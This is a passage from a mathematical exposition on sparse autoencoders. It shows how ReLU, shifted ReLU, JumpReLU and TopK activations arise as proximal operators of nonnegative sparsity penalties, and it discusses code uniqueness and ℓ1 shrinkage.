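# ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK as proximal operators of nonnegative sparsity penalties

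## Nonnegative codes, proximal operators and the one-step encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), each layer of the larger network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector x. Single entries of x seldom have a meaning that a person can name. An SAE rewrites x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction matches one concept. Some appear to, such as directions in language models that are associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script, and directions in protein models that correlate with binding sites (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, *Projecting Assumptions*, 2025).

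The network has one hidden layer. If x has n entries and the hidden layer has m units, the SAE computes

u = Wᵀx + b_e,  z = σ(u),  x̂ = Dz + b.

W and D are n × m matrices, b_e and b are bias vectors, and training adjusts all four. The vector u holds the pre-activations. The activation function σ turns them into the code z, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder turns z into the reconstruction x̂. A latent is one coordinate of the code; it is active on an input when it is positive. D is the dictionary and its columns d_1, …, d_m are the atoms, so Dz is the sum of the atoms d_i with weights z_i. Usually m is much larger than n. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trained SAEs with m = 16n and limited their TopK models to about n/10 active latents per input, or roughly one in 160.

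SAE designs differ mainly in σ. ReLU (the rectified linear unit) sets negative pre-activations to zero. JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, as the state of the art.

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK came into use because they take little compute and they work. Each also gives the exact solution to a small optimization problem, finding the nonnegative code closest to u when active latents are penalized. The form of the penalty determines the activation function. This small problem comes from a larger one that the SAE solves only approximately.

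### The factorization problem

Suppose there were no encoder and one could pick the best code for every input directly. The task would be to minimize, on average over the data,

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z)

over the dictionary D, the bias b and a separate code z ≥ 0 for each x. The squared term is the reconstruction error. R is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ > 0 sets its weight. The usual name for the joint problem is dictionary learning, and for the problem of finding z with D and b held fixed, sparse coding.

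If the columns of a matrix X are the inputs with b subtracted, and the columns of Z are the codes, the problem is a factorization X ≈ DZ with Z ≥ 0. This is semi-nonnegative factorization, because D may have entries of either sign, whereas classical nonnegative matrix factorization requires both factors to be nonnegative.

Z is nonnegative largely for the sake of interpretation. A nonnegative coefficient measures how strongly a direction is present, and zero means it is absent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specialized domains, calls this "activation strength". The same reasoning doesn't justify a nonnegative D, because activation vectors have entries of both signs and a concept may raise some entries while lowering others. With D ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0, no coordinate of the reconstruction could fall below the corresponding entry of b. A signed D removes that restriction. The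 reachable points then form a cone with its tip at b, and n + 1 suitably placed atoms are enough for the cone to fill the whole space.

Zhu and colleagues' main objection to existing SAEs is that nonnegativity requires two latents for a pair of opposite concepts. Many concepts have an opposite, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A signed coefficient could represent both ends of such an axis with one atom, but a nonnegative code needs a second atom pointing the other way. Their remedy, AbsTopK, drops the constraint and keeps the k entries of largest magnitude along with their signs.

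They describe the constraint as discarding half of the representation space, which seems too strong. A single atom can reach only half of its line, but any signed code over a dictionary D becomes a nonnegative code over the doubled dictionary [D, −D], with the positive parts assigned to D and the negative parts to −D. The reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same. The drawbacks are that the dictionary is larger and that one has to recognize two latents as one axis. These may still be serious for someone who wants to read or steer a model along that axis.

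The factorization objective can also be lowered without making the codes sparser, unless the atoms' length is constrained. Suppose R is the ℓ1 penalty, ‖z‖₁, which for nonnegative codes is the sum of the entries. Multiplying every atom by 10 and dividing every code by 10 leaves the product Dz unchanged but reduces the penalty to a tenth. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero, so the objective has no useful minimum. Hindupur and colleagues prevent this by requiring each atom to lie in the unit ball, so its length is at most 1. Under an ℓ1 penalty, every atom in use then ends up with length exactly 1, because lengthening a shorter one would allow a smaller coefficient.

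The ℓ0 penalty, ‖z‖₀, counts the nonzero entries of z. Positive rescaling does not change that count, so the loophole does not arise under this penalty or under a hard limit of k active latents. Fixed norms are still convenient, because coefficients are hard to compare when their atoms differ in length. They also affect what an encoder does, as the derivation below shows. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the normalization of decoder columns, the training objective and the sparsity mechanism among the factors that jointly determine which features an SAE learns.

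### Proximal operators

The tool that links penalties to activation functions is the proximal operator. For a penalty r, it maps a vector u to

prox_r(u) = the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + r(z).

The solution is a compromise between the squared distance, which keeps z near u, and r, which moves z towards codes with a low penalty. With r = 0, the operator returns u unchanged.

The same definition covers constraints if they are written as indicator functions. The indicator ι_A of a set A is 0 on A and +∞ elsewhere, so adding it to an objective restricts the minimization to A. The proximal operator of ι_A therefore returns the point of A nearest to u, which is the projection of u onto A. Multiplying ι_A by λ > 0 leaves it unchanged, so a pure constraint has no strength to tune.

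If the penalty is a sum of one term per coordinate, the minimization splits into m scalar problems, and each entry of z depends only on the matching entry of u. The ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ0 penalty and the constraint z ≥ 0 all split this way. A limit on the number of active latents does not, because whether one latent may be active depends on the others.

A convex penalty also makes the minimizer unique, under the usual regularity conditions. Without convexity there can be ties. For example, among vectors with at most one nonzero entry, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally close to (1, 1). Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, therefore call a function a proximity operator of r if it returns one of the minimizers for each input. An implementation also has to select one, for instance by keeping the entry with the lower index.

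### From a gradient step to an encoder

Now hold D and b fixed and look for the code of a single input x. The reconstruction error g(z) = ½‖x − Dz − b‖² is smooth, with gradient Dᵀ(Dz + b − x). The penalty usually is not smooth, so plain gradient descent on the sum does not apply. The proximal gradient method treats the parts differently. Near the current code z⁽ᵗ⁾ it replaces g by its linear approximation plus a quadratic term that discourages long moves, and it keeps the penalty exact. The next code minimizes

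∇g(z⁽ᵗ⁾)ᵀ(z − z⁽ᵗ⁾) + (1/2μ)‖z − z⁽ᵗ⁾‖² + λR(z),

where μ > 0 is the step size. Completing the square turns the first two terms into (1/2μ)‖z − (z⁽ᵗ⁾ − μ∇g(z⁽ᵗ⁾))‖², up to a constant. After multiplication by μ, what remains is the definition of a proximal operator:

z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = prox_{μλR}(z⁽ᵗ⁾ − μDᵀ(Dz⁽ᵗ⁾ + b − x)).

Each iteration is an ordinary gradient step on the reconstruction error followed by the proximal operator of the penalty, whose weight is now μλ.

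Start from the empty code z⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and set μ = 1. The term Dz⁽⁰⁾ vanishes and the first iteration is

z⁽¹⁾ = prox_{λR}(Dᵀx − Dᵀb).

Coordinate i of the vector inside the brackets is d_iᵀ(x − b), the overlap between atom i and the centred input. If the atom has length 1, this is the coefficient that would fit x best if no other atom were in use. An atom of length 2 in the same direction would have twice the overlap, so it would more easily pass a threshold or rank among the top k. The atoms' norms therefore matter here even when the penalty depends only on the number of nonzero coefficients.

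The last move is to let training choose the matrix and the bias. Zhu and colleagues replace Dᵀ by a free matrix Wᵀ and −Dᵀb by a free vector b_e, on the grounds that one step with the original parameters gives only an approximate solution and learned parameters can do better. The result is

z = prox_{λR}(Wᵀx + b_e),

which is the SAE encoder, with the proximal operator in the place of σ. It is a one-step encoder: the first iteration of an algorithm that would normally run for many. The activation function solves its own problem exactly, for whatever u it receives. The code it returns is in general not the solution of the sparse coding problem for x, unless the atoms are orthonormal and the encoder keeps W = D and b_e = −Dᵀb.

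Setting μ = 1 makes the step too long for an overcomplete dictionary with unit-length atoms. The standard algorithm for the ℓ1 penalty requires 1/μ to exceed the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The eigenvalues add up to m and at most n of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least m/n. With 16 atoms per dimension, the step must therefore be shorter than 1/16. A learned encoder can absorb the shorter step into its weights, because W = μD and b_e = −μDᵀb give exactly the pre-activations of a step of length μ. The penalty weight in the activation must then be μλ. An SAE encoder therefore matches a valid first iteration only up to this rescaling, which training may or may not find.

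Training minimizes the factorization problem's objective with the encoder's output substituted for z. The penalty can therefore appear both inside the activation function and as a term of the loss, and Zhu and colleagues point out that practitioners may weight the two differently. A TopK SAE needs no penalty in the loss because its activation function already enforces the sparsity limit.

Three choices of R give the activation functions in common use:

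| Activation | Output at coordinate i | Penalty, together with z ≥ 0 | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ReLU | max(u_i − λ, 0) | λ‖z‖₁ | yes |
| JumpReLU with threshold θ = √(2λ) | u_i if u_i ≥ θ, otherwise 0 | λ‖z‖₀ | no |
| TopK | max(u_i, 0) if u_i is among the k largest entries, otherwise 0 | no charge, but ‖z‖₀ ≤ k | no |

Plain ReLU is the limit of the first row as λ goes to zero, when only the constraint z ≥ 0 is left.

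### Where the correspondence comes from

Most of these ideas predate SAEs. For the ℓ1 penalty without a sign constraint, the proximal gradient method is the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol published in 2004. Its proximal step, soft thresholding, moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting an entry to zero if it would otherwise change sign. ISTA finds good codes but is slow, and even an accelerated version can take several dozen iterations per input.

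In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) introduced Learned ISTA, which cuts the iterations to a small fixed number and trains the matrices and thresholds instead of computing them from the dictionary. They trained the encoder to match optimal codes that a conventional solver had already computed for a fixed dictionary. An SAE instead learns its dictionary and encoder together, without optimal codes as targets.

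As a baseline they used a single layer, a trainable matrix followed by a coordinate-wise nonlinearity, which is nearly the form of today's SAE encoder. In one experiment they let training determine the shape of the nonlinearity. The learned shape was very close to soft thresholding, with slightly rounded corners, and predicted the codes only slightly better. This modestly supports the proximal reading, though the experiment used ℓ1 codes of either sign and trained the encoder to predict optimal codes. They also faulted the single layer because its latents cannot inhibit one another when several could account for the same input, a defect shared by SAE encoders with a coordinate-wise activation.

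Combettes and Pesquet (2018) showed a more general result in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*. A function from the real line to itself is nondecreasing, 1-Lipschitz (two outputs are never further apart than their inputs) and zero at zero if and only if it is the proximal operator of a lower semicontinuous convex function that has a minimum at zero. Lower semicontinuity is a mild regularity condition. The core of the theorem, without the condition at zero, goes back to their earlier work.

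Convexity imposes the Lipschitz bound. Where the penalty φ is differentiable, the minimizer z satisfies u = z + φ′(z). If φ is convex, φ′ never decreases, so raising z by some amount requires raising u by at least as much.

ReLU passes the test, and its penalty is the indicator of [0, ∞). Shifted ReLU also passes. JumpReLU fails because an arbitrarily small increase in u across the threshold makes the output jump from 0 to θ. TopK acts on whole vectors, where Moreau's corresponding condition also requires that the operator not increase distances. For k = 1, the inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are about 0.014 apart, but the outputs (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01) are about 1.43 apart, so TopK fails too, and no convex penalty can produce either JumpReLU or TopK.

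JumpReLU is the proximal operator of a nonconvex penalty. Gribonval and Nikolova proved that a scalar function is the proximal operator of some penalty, convex or not, exactly when it never decreases. JumpReLU meets this condition, and the function no longer has to be Lipschitz. GELU and swish, which are popular in language models, fail the condition because they dip below zero before they rise. *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* (Mezidi, Patracone and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves them out of a framework that covers a broad range of other activations.

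For SAEs, Hindupur and colleagues had already described ReLU as a projection onto the nonnegative vectors and TopK as a projection onto the nonnegative vectors with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU did not fit this description as neatly, so they wrote it as a ReLU plus a separate step function. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues covered all three activations in a single lemma by allowing penalties as well as constraints, and they presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. The individual calculations are short and mostly familiar from signal processing, but the lemma adds a common framework in which choosing an activation function for an SAE amounts to choosing a penalty.

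A small example makes the differences concrete. Take four latents with pre-activations

u = (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8).

Only the last entry violates nonnegativity. The other three are positive but very unequal, so it matters whether a penalty grows with the size of each entry, adds a fixed amount per active latent, or caps the number of active latents. The empty code z = 0 incurs no penalty under any of the three, so its objective value is ½‖u‖² = 5.62, and no solution can have a higher one. Because u is given, the comparison doesn't depend on the encoder's weights.

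## Plain ReLU: nonnegativity without a sparsity penalty

Suppose the only restriction on the code is z ≥ 0. The proximal problem is then to find the nonnegative vector closest to u, and since squared distance is a sum over coordinates, each coordinate has its own small problem. If u_i ≥ 0, choosing z_i = u_i makes its term zero. If u_i < 0, any allowed z_i gives

(z_i − u_i)² = z_i² + 2z_i|u_i| + u_i²,

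which is smallest at z_i = 0. The solution is max(u_i, 0) in every coordinate, so ReLU is the projection onto the nonnegative orthant, the set of vectors with no negative entry.

For the example vector (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8), ReLU returns (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0). The objective value is ½ · 0.8² = 0.32, all from the last coordinate. The third latent stays at 0.4, although it is much weaker than the first, because the nonnegativity constraint adds no penalty for positive values.

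Plain ReLU outputs zero only where a pre-activation is zero or negative. Latent i is active on the half-space of inputs where w_iᵀx + b_{e,i} > 0 (w_i is column i of W), which Hindupur and colleagues call its receptive field. If pre-activations were positive as often as negative, half the latents would be active on a typical input. With 16n latents for n-dimensional inputs, that would be 8n active latents, compared with about n/10 in the TopK models of Zhu and colleagues. A negative encoder bias lowers this number by acting as an ℓ1 penalty, which plain ReLU does not have.

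### The factorization that remains

Without a sparsity penalty, sparse coding for one input x minimizes ½‖x − Dz − b‖² over z ≥ 0, a problem called nonnegative least squares. At a solution, no atom has a positive inner product with the residual x − b − Dz, because raising that atom's coefficient would then reduce the error. Active atoms have zero inner product with the residual. If the atoms are orthonormal, these conditions give z_i = max(d_iᵀ(x − b), 0), which is what the one-step encoder computes.

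The error can reach zero if and only if x − b lies in the cone spanned by the atoms, the set of all Dz with z ≥ 0. As few as n + 1 atoms can be enough for this cone to contain every point in n dimensions. One such dictionary consists of the n coordinate directions and an atom pointing along −(1, 1, …, 1). Subtracting a large enough multiple of the last atom from any point leaves only nonnegative coordinates, which the other atoms can reconstruct. This dictionary reconstructs every data set perfectly without depending on the data, so a dictionary of meaningful directions cannot score better on the unpenalized objective.

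The objective does not determine the codes either. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of the cone has a code with at most n active latents, but a denser code with the same reconstruction has the same objective value.

### When only one nonnegative code fits

For some fixed dictionaries, nonnegativity can make the code of a given input unique. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations*, proved that a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code is the only nonnegative code for its input if some vector h satisfies hᵀd_i > 0 for every atom d_i. This condition means that all atoms lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin.

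The half-space condition has an immediate consequence. If x − b = Dz, multiplying both sides by hᵀ gives

hᵀ(x − b) = Σ (hᵀd_i) z_i.

Since the left side doesn't depend on the code, every exact nonnegative code for x has the same weighted sum of entries z_i, with positive weights hᵀd_i. An ℓ1 penalty with those weights is equal for all of these codes, so minimizing it doesn't single one out. The equation also limits each z_i to at most hᵀ(x − b)/(hᵀd_i), which makes the set of exact codes bounded.

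Uniqueness also requires a standard fact about ℓ1 minimization, that when the atoms overlap little enough, a sufficiently sparse code has a smaller ℓ1 norm than any other exact code. Rescaling each atom by 1/(hᵀd_i) and its coefficient by hᵀd_i turns the weighted sum into an ordinary sum, which is the ℓ1 norm of a nonnegative code. All exact nonnegative codes then have the same ℓ1 norm, so the sparse code must be the only one. How sparse it must be depends on the dictionary's coherence, a measure of the overlap between atoms. Bruckstein and his coauthors also showed that transforming the equations first can improve the coherence and so relax this requirement.

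An example in the plane shows why both requirements matter. Let the atoms be

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), d_3 = (0, 1).

With h = (1, 1) the weights are 1, 1.4 and 1, so the half-space condition holds. The input x − b = (2, 0) has only one nonnegative code, (2, 0, 0), because any use of d_2 or d_3 would make the second coordinate positive. The input x − b = d_2 also has a code with one active latent, (0, 1, 0), but it is not unique, since (0.6, 0, 0.8) and every mixture of the two are also codes for this input. The weighted sums of (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) are necessarily both 1.4. Their ordinary ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.4, so minimizing an unweighted penalty would still select the single atom.

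*Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) uses a criterion that separates these two cases. For a code with support S, there must be a hyperplane through the origin that contains the active atoms and has every other atom strictly on one side. Its normal vector w then satisfies wᵀd_i = 0 on S and, with the sign chosen suitably, wᵀd_i > 0 elsewhere. It follows that wᵀ(x − b) = 0, so any other nonnegative code for x must put zero weight on every atom outside S. If the active atoms are linearly independent, their coefficients are fixed too. In the example, d_1 meets the criterion with w = (0, 1), but d_2 fails it because the line through d_2 has one of the other atoms on each side.

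A code with at most k active latents is the only nonnegative code with its reconstruction if every nonzero null vector of D (a vector v with Dv = 0) has at least k + 1 negative entries. Two codes with the same reconstruction differ by a null vector, and moving from a sparse code to another nonnegative code can lower only the active entries, of which there are at most k. Conversely, if a nonzero null vector has k or fewer negative entries, its positive part and its negative part with the signs reversed are two codes for the same input. In the plane, d_2 = 0.6d_1 + 0.8d_3 gives the null vector (0.6, −1, 0.8), which has one negative entry, so uniqueness is not guaranteed even for k = 1.

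### Neighborly polytopes

The same criterion has a geometric form. If the atoms are rescaled so that hᵀd_i = 1 for every i, they lie on one flat slice of the cone, and their convex hull is a polytope of at most n − 1 dimensions. A suitably rescaled input is a weighted average of the polytope's corners. Codes with at most k active latents are all unique if every atom is a corner and every k corners span a face, a property called k-neighborliness. In three dimensions, only the tetrahedron has an edge between every two corners, but in four or more dimensions, such polytopes can have arbitrarily many corners.

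Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, state this equivalence for the convex hull of the atoms without rescaling, where it can fail. The three atoms in the plane are all corners of their triangle, yet the code of d_2 is not unique. Rescaling puts d_2 on the segment between the other two atoms, so it is no longer a corner.

They also prove that a guarantee for every code with k active latents requires n ≥ 2k + 1, and cite a special dictionary built from Fourier vectors that attains this bound. An SAE with k near n/10 satisfies the bound easily, so the number of dimensions does not rule out such a guarantee.

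The half-space condition is much harder to meet. Wang and colleagues show that no nonnegative code can be unique without it. If no suitable h exists, the origin lies in the convex hull of the atoms, so there is a nonzero v ≥ 0 with Dv = 0. Adding any positive multiple of v to a code keeps the code nonnegative and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This holds however sparse the code is, even for the empty code.

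For a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero, they quote the exact probability of failure. The corresponding probability that the half-space condition holds is

2^{−(m−1)} Σ_{j=0}^{n−1} C(m − 1, j),

where C denotes the binomial coefficient. This is the chance of at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 fair coin tosses. It equals one half at m = 2n and falls quickly beyond that. With 10 dimensions and 160 atoms it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

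Wang and colleagues proved that random dictionaries of zeros and ones, with a row of ones added, allow unique codes whose number of active latents grows in proportion to the number of atoms, for any fixed ratio of dimensions to atoms. The earlier coherence argument gave only square-root growth. Every atom in these dictionaries has nonnegative entries and a positive last entry, so a suitable h always exists. The same is true of classical nonnegative matrix factorization, where h = (1, …, 1) works for any dictionary without zero columns. Semi-nonnegative factorization drops the sign constraint on D, so a suitable h is no longer guaranteed.

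In 2005, Donoho and Tanner had used neighborly polytopes to determine when the nonnegative code with the smallest sum is also the sparsest. They added the origin to the polytope and required only that sets of k atoms span faces of the enlarged body. This condition can hold when the half-space condition fails. For most large systems with twice as many atoms as dimensions, minimizing the sum finds the sparsest code if that code has fewer than roughly n/2 active latents. For about half of such Gaussian dictionaries, nonnegativity alone leaves infinitely many codes, so the sum must also be minimized to pick out the sparsest one.

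### Inputs that do not fit exactly

Activation vectors are rarely exact sparse combinations of atoms, and the half-space condition is too weak when there is noise. Slawski and Hein demonstrate this with orthonormal atoms, which satisfy the condition (take h as their sum). They apply nonnegative least squares to pure Gaussian noise, for which the correct code is all zeros. The solution is instead ReLU applied to the overlaps. On average, half of its entries are positive, and it reproduces about half of the noise energy in the span of the atoms.

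A margin in the half-space condition helps. For unit-length atoms, let τ₀ be the distance from the origin to their convex hull. This distance is positive exactly when the half-space condition holds, but for m orthonormal atoms it is only 1/√m. If τ₀ stays above some positive constant τ as the dictionary grows, every atom has a component of at least τ along a common direction. A nonnegative code whose entries sum to s then produces a reconstruction of length at least τs, so a code with a large sum fits badly unless the input has a large component in that direction.

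Slawski and Hein call such dictionaries self-regularizing. For pure noise, they rewrite the least-squares objective as a modified fitting term plus τ² times the squared sum of the code, up to a small random remainder. The second term acts like an ℓ1 penalty, although the original objective has no explicit penalty. For self-regularizing dictionaries, they bound the prediction error at the same order as for ℓ1-penalized regression, with worse constants but no λ to tune. Small spurious coefficients can remain, which they propose removing by hard thresholding after solving the problem.

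For a given dictionary, the margin τ₀ cannot exceed the length of the average atom. If the atoms point in all directions and their average is close to zero, there is almost no self-regularization. The exact value of τ₀ comes from a quadratic program, which Slawski and Hein recommend solving before relying on nonnegative least squares.

### Opposite atoms and SAE decoders

A signed dictionary can violate the half-space condition with just two atoms. If d and −d are both present, no h has a positive inner product with each. Adding the same amount t to both latents changes nothing, because

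(z_i + t)d + (z_j + t)(−d) = z_i d − z_j d.

If two latents have decoder directions d and −d, the codes (3, 0), (4, 1) and (103, 100) all reconstruct a component of size 3 along d, so the unpenalized objective is the same for all three. Their ℓ1 norms are 3, 5 and 203, so any positive ℓ1 penalty selects (3, 0). An ℓ0 penalty also selects (3, 0), because it has one nonzero entry and the others have two.

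Learning pairs of opposite atoms can help an SAE represent concepts with two opposite ends. In a trained decoder, the two atoms may be only approximately opposite. The half-space condition can then still hold, but with a small margin. If two unit atoms have inner product −0.98, their midpoint has length 0.1, so τ₀ is at most 0.1.

The half-space condition is restrictive even without opposite pairs, because it makes hᵀ(x̂ − b) positive for every input with an active latent. All reconstructions then lie on one side of b, so b cannot be their average. Classical dictionary learning often uses mean-centered data and no bias. No dictionary that satisfies the condition can reconstruct such data exactly, unless every data point is zero. An SAE could instead learn a b at the edge of the data, but accurate reconstruction does not require this. By default, we should expect that the half-space condition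 fails for a decoder with many more atoms than dimensions, and that nonnegativity alone does not determine the codes.

A plain ReLU encoder still returns a single code for each input. With W = D and b_e = −Dᵀb, the pre-activations for d and −d are dᵀ(x − b) and its negative, so at most one latent of the pair is active, even without a penalty in the objective. With separately trained weights and biases, both latents can be active at once.

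The description of ReLU as the ℓ1 case with λ → 0 is exact for the activation function but not for the sparse coding problem. In the example, any λ > 0 excludes the codes (4, 1) and (103, 100), but both are solutions at λ = 0. Zhu and colleagues use the vanishing penalty to explain why JumpReLU and TopK SAEs perform better than ReLU SAEs. This explanation is not sufficient for trained models, because the usual ReLU SAE has an ℓ1 term in its training loss and a bias that can act as a threshold.

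## Shifted ReLU: the nonnegative ℓ1 penalty

With an ℓ1 penalty, which charges each latent in proportion to its value, the problem for each coordinate is to minimize ½(z − u)² + λz over z ≥ 0. Completing the square gives

½(z − u)² + λz = ½(z − (u − λ))² + λu − ½λ².

The last two terms don't depend on z, so they don't affect the minimizer. The remaining problem is the plain ReLU problem with u − λ in place of u, so its minimizer is max(u − λ, 0).

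Comparing rates gives the same answer. When z is below u, increasing it reduces the squared term at rate u − z and adds to the penalty at rate λ. Increasing z therefore lowers the objective until the two rates are equal, at z = u − λ. If u is at most λ, any increase from zero raises the objective, so the latent stays at zero.

With λ = 0.5, the example vector (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8) becomes (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0). The third latent, which plain ReLU left at 0.4, is now off, and the two remaining latents are each 0.5 lower. The objective is 2.25. Keeping those two latents at their original values, (3, 1.2, 0, 0), would give 2.5, because lowering them adds 0.25 to the squared term but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

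Without the sign constraint, the ℓ1 penalty gives ordinary soft thresholding, sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0). *A Survey on Nonconvex Regularization Based Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery* (Wen, Chu and colleagues, 2018) lists it with the operators of half a dozen other penalties. Soft thresholding would turn the last coordinate of the example, −0.8, into −0.3. Shifted ReLU is soft thresholding followed by ReLU.

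The size of the shift depends on the coefficient of the squared term. Most SAE papers omit the factor ½, which halves the shift, since the minimizer of (z − u)² + λz is max(u − λ/2, 0). With λ = 0.5, the example vector becomes (2.75, 0.95, 0.15, 0), and the third latent is active again. Some training code also divides the squared error by the number of dimensions n, which makes the shift λn/2. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only after conversion to a common loss.

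### The encoder bias as a penalty weight

SAE encoders rarely contain an explicit λ. They contain a bias, which can do the same thing. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard ReLU encoder as one that subtracts the decoder bias b from the input before applying the weights. Latent i then has the value

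max(w_iᵀ(x − b) + β_i, 0),

where β_i is its encoder bias. If w_i = d_i, this is a shifted ReLU applied to the overlap d_iᵀ(x − b), with penalty weight λ_i = −β_i. Each latent has its own bias, so the penalty is a weighted sum Σ λ_i z_i. The derivation above works one coordinate at a time and goes through unchanged.

When an encoder applies the weights directly to x, as in u = Wᵀx + b_e, part of its bias only centres the input. The remaining part, β_i = b_{e,i} + w_iᵀb, acts as a penalty with weight −β_i. For example, if w_iᵀb = 0.7, a bias of −1 gives a penalty weight of 0.3. A bias of −0.4 gives a weight of −0.3, even though the bias is negative.

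With a negative weight, the penalty term decreases as z grows, so it can hardly be called a sparsity penalty. If the term is −0.3z, the latent takes the value u + 0.3 whenever that is positive, which makes it active even on an input that has no overlap with its atom. The proximal problem still has exactly one solution, since the squared term eventually outgrows any linear term. But the output at u = 0 is no longer zero, so this case lies outside the theorem of Combettes and Pesquet, which covers penalties with a minimum at zero.

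Recovering an ℓ1 weight from a trained bias also requires knowing the encoder's step size μ. If W = μD, then β_i = −μλ_i, so with μ = 1/16, a bias of −0.3 corresponds to a weight of 4.8 in the sparse coding problem. If training has turned w_i away from the direction of d_i, the bias still sets the ℓ1 weight in the proximal problem that the activation solves, but no value of λ_i in the sparse coding problem corresponds to it exactly.

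In a ReLU, the bias sets both the level above which a latent is active and the point from which its value is measured, so the two cannot be chosen separately. An appendix to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a preprint of the same work, illustrates the problem with a concept that is present half the time. When the concept is present, the overlap with the encoder direction is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. When it is absent, other concepts that are not orthogonal to it produce noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

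A threshold at 0 gives the right values when the concept is present, but the latent is also active on half of the inputs without it. Moving the threshold to 1 reduces these false activations to about 16% of the inputs without the concept and misses only about 2% of the real ones. It also lowers the average output when the concept is present from 2 to about 1. Doubling the encoder weights and bias restores the average but also doubles the differences between outputs, so overlaps of 1.5 and 2.5 give outputs of 1 and 3. Nobody had tested the model on real activations when the preprint appeared, and it is mainly useful for building intuition.

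The appendix also includes a guess about why latents in real SAEs often have many weak activations that are hard to interpret. With an ℓ1 penalty, a false activation of 0.01 adds only 0.01λ to the loss. Raising the threshold to remove it would distort every strong activation of the same latent, which would increase the reconstruction error by far more.

### Shrinkage

The ℓ1 objective itself causes the distortion, so a perfect encoder would not remove it. Suppose x − b = a·d, where d is a single atom of length 1 and a > λ. The best code that uses this atom minimizes ½(a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ. The reconstruction error is then λd, which has length λ for any such a.

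For λ = 0.5, an atom with strength 10 loses 5% of its value, an atom with strength 1 loses half, and an atom weaker than 0.5 is set to zero. Wen and colleagues call this the bias problem of the ℓ1 penalty, because it shrinks a large coefficient by the same amount as a small one, even though the large one's size gives no reason to think it is noise.

With several active atoms, the amount depends on how they overlap. At the optimum, each active atom must have an inner product of exactly λ with the remaining error. Write D_S for the matrix of active atoms and assume they are linearly independent. Their coefficients are then the least-squares coefficients minus

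λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. If the atoms are orthonormal, each coefficient is λ too low, and k active atoms together produce an error of length λ√k on an input they could have fitted exactly. For two unit atoms with inner product c, each coefficient is λ/(1 + c) too low. That is two thirds of λ at c = 0.5 and twice λ at c = −0.5. Atoms that point in similar directions share the loss, and atoms that partly cancel each other lose more.

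The same bias is well known in the lasso, a method for linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients. One standard remedy is to let the lasso choose the variables and then refit their coefficients without the penalty. Another is to replace ℓ1 with a nonconvex penalty that doesn't shrink large values. Wen and colleagues find that when the signal is not strictly sparse, or the noise is strong, nonconvex penalties often improve only slightly on ℓ1 and may not justify a slower and less stable algorithm. Activation vectors may well be signals of this kind, so the bias of ℓ1 doesn't by itself show that another penalty would do better on them.

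### Atom norms set the effective penalty

The calculation for a single atom assumed that d has length 1. If d has length s instead, and a is still the size of the component to be reconstructed, the objective is ½(a − sz)² + λz. The reconstructed size sz is then a − λ/s when a > λ/s, and 0 otherwise. The effective penalty weight is λ/s, which approaches 0 as s grows. With λ = 0.5, increasing s from 1 to 10 reduces both the shrinkage and the threshold for using the atom from 0.5 to 0.05. Lengthening the atom therefore cannot remove the shrinkage without also removing the pressure towards sparsity.

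Constraining the atom norms closes this scaling loophole. It is enough to require norms of at most 1 rather than exactly 1, and this looser constraint can help distinguish productive atoms from unproductive ones.

A different fix changes the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use a version that Conerly and colleagues had introduced the same year, in which each latent's value is multiplied by the length of its atom:

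λ Σ z_i‖d_i‖.

Scaling an atom up now raises the penalty per unit of z by the same factor, so it no longer lowers the penalty for the same reconstruction. For the single atom of length s, the objective becomes ½(a − sz)² + λsz, and the reconstructed size is a − λ for every s, so the shrinkage by λ remains. When the researchers used the weighted penalty to train Gated SAEs, an architecture described below, they also no longer had to reinitialize latents that had stopped activating.

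### Measurements in trained SAEs

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey drew attention to shrinkage in language-model SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Their loss divided the squared error by the dimension and used an ℓ1 weight of 0.002. By the conversion above, the activation of an isolated unit atom should fall by 0.002 · 512/2, or about 0.51.

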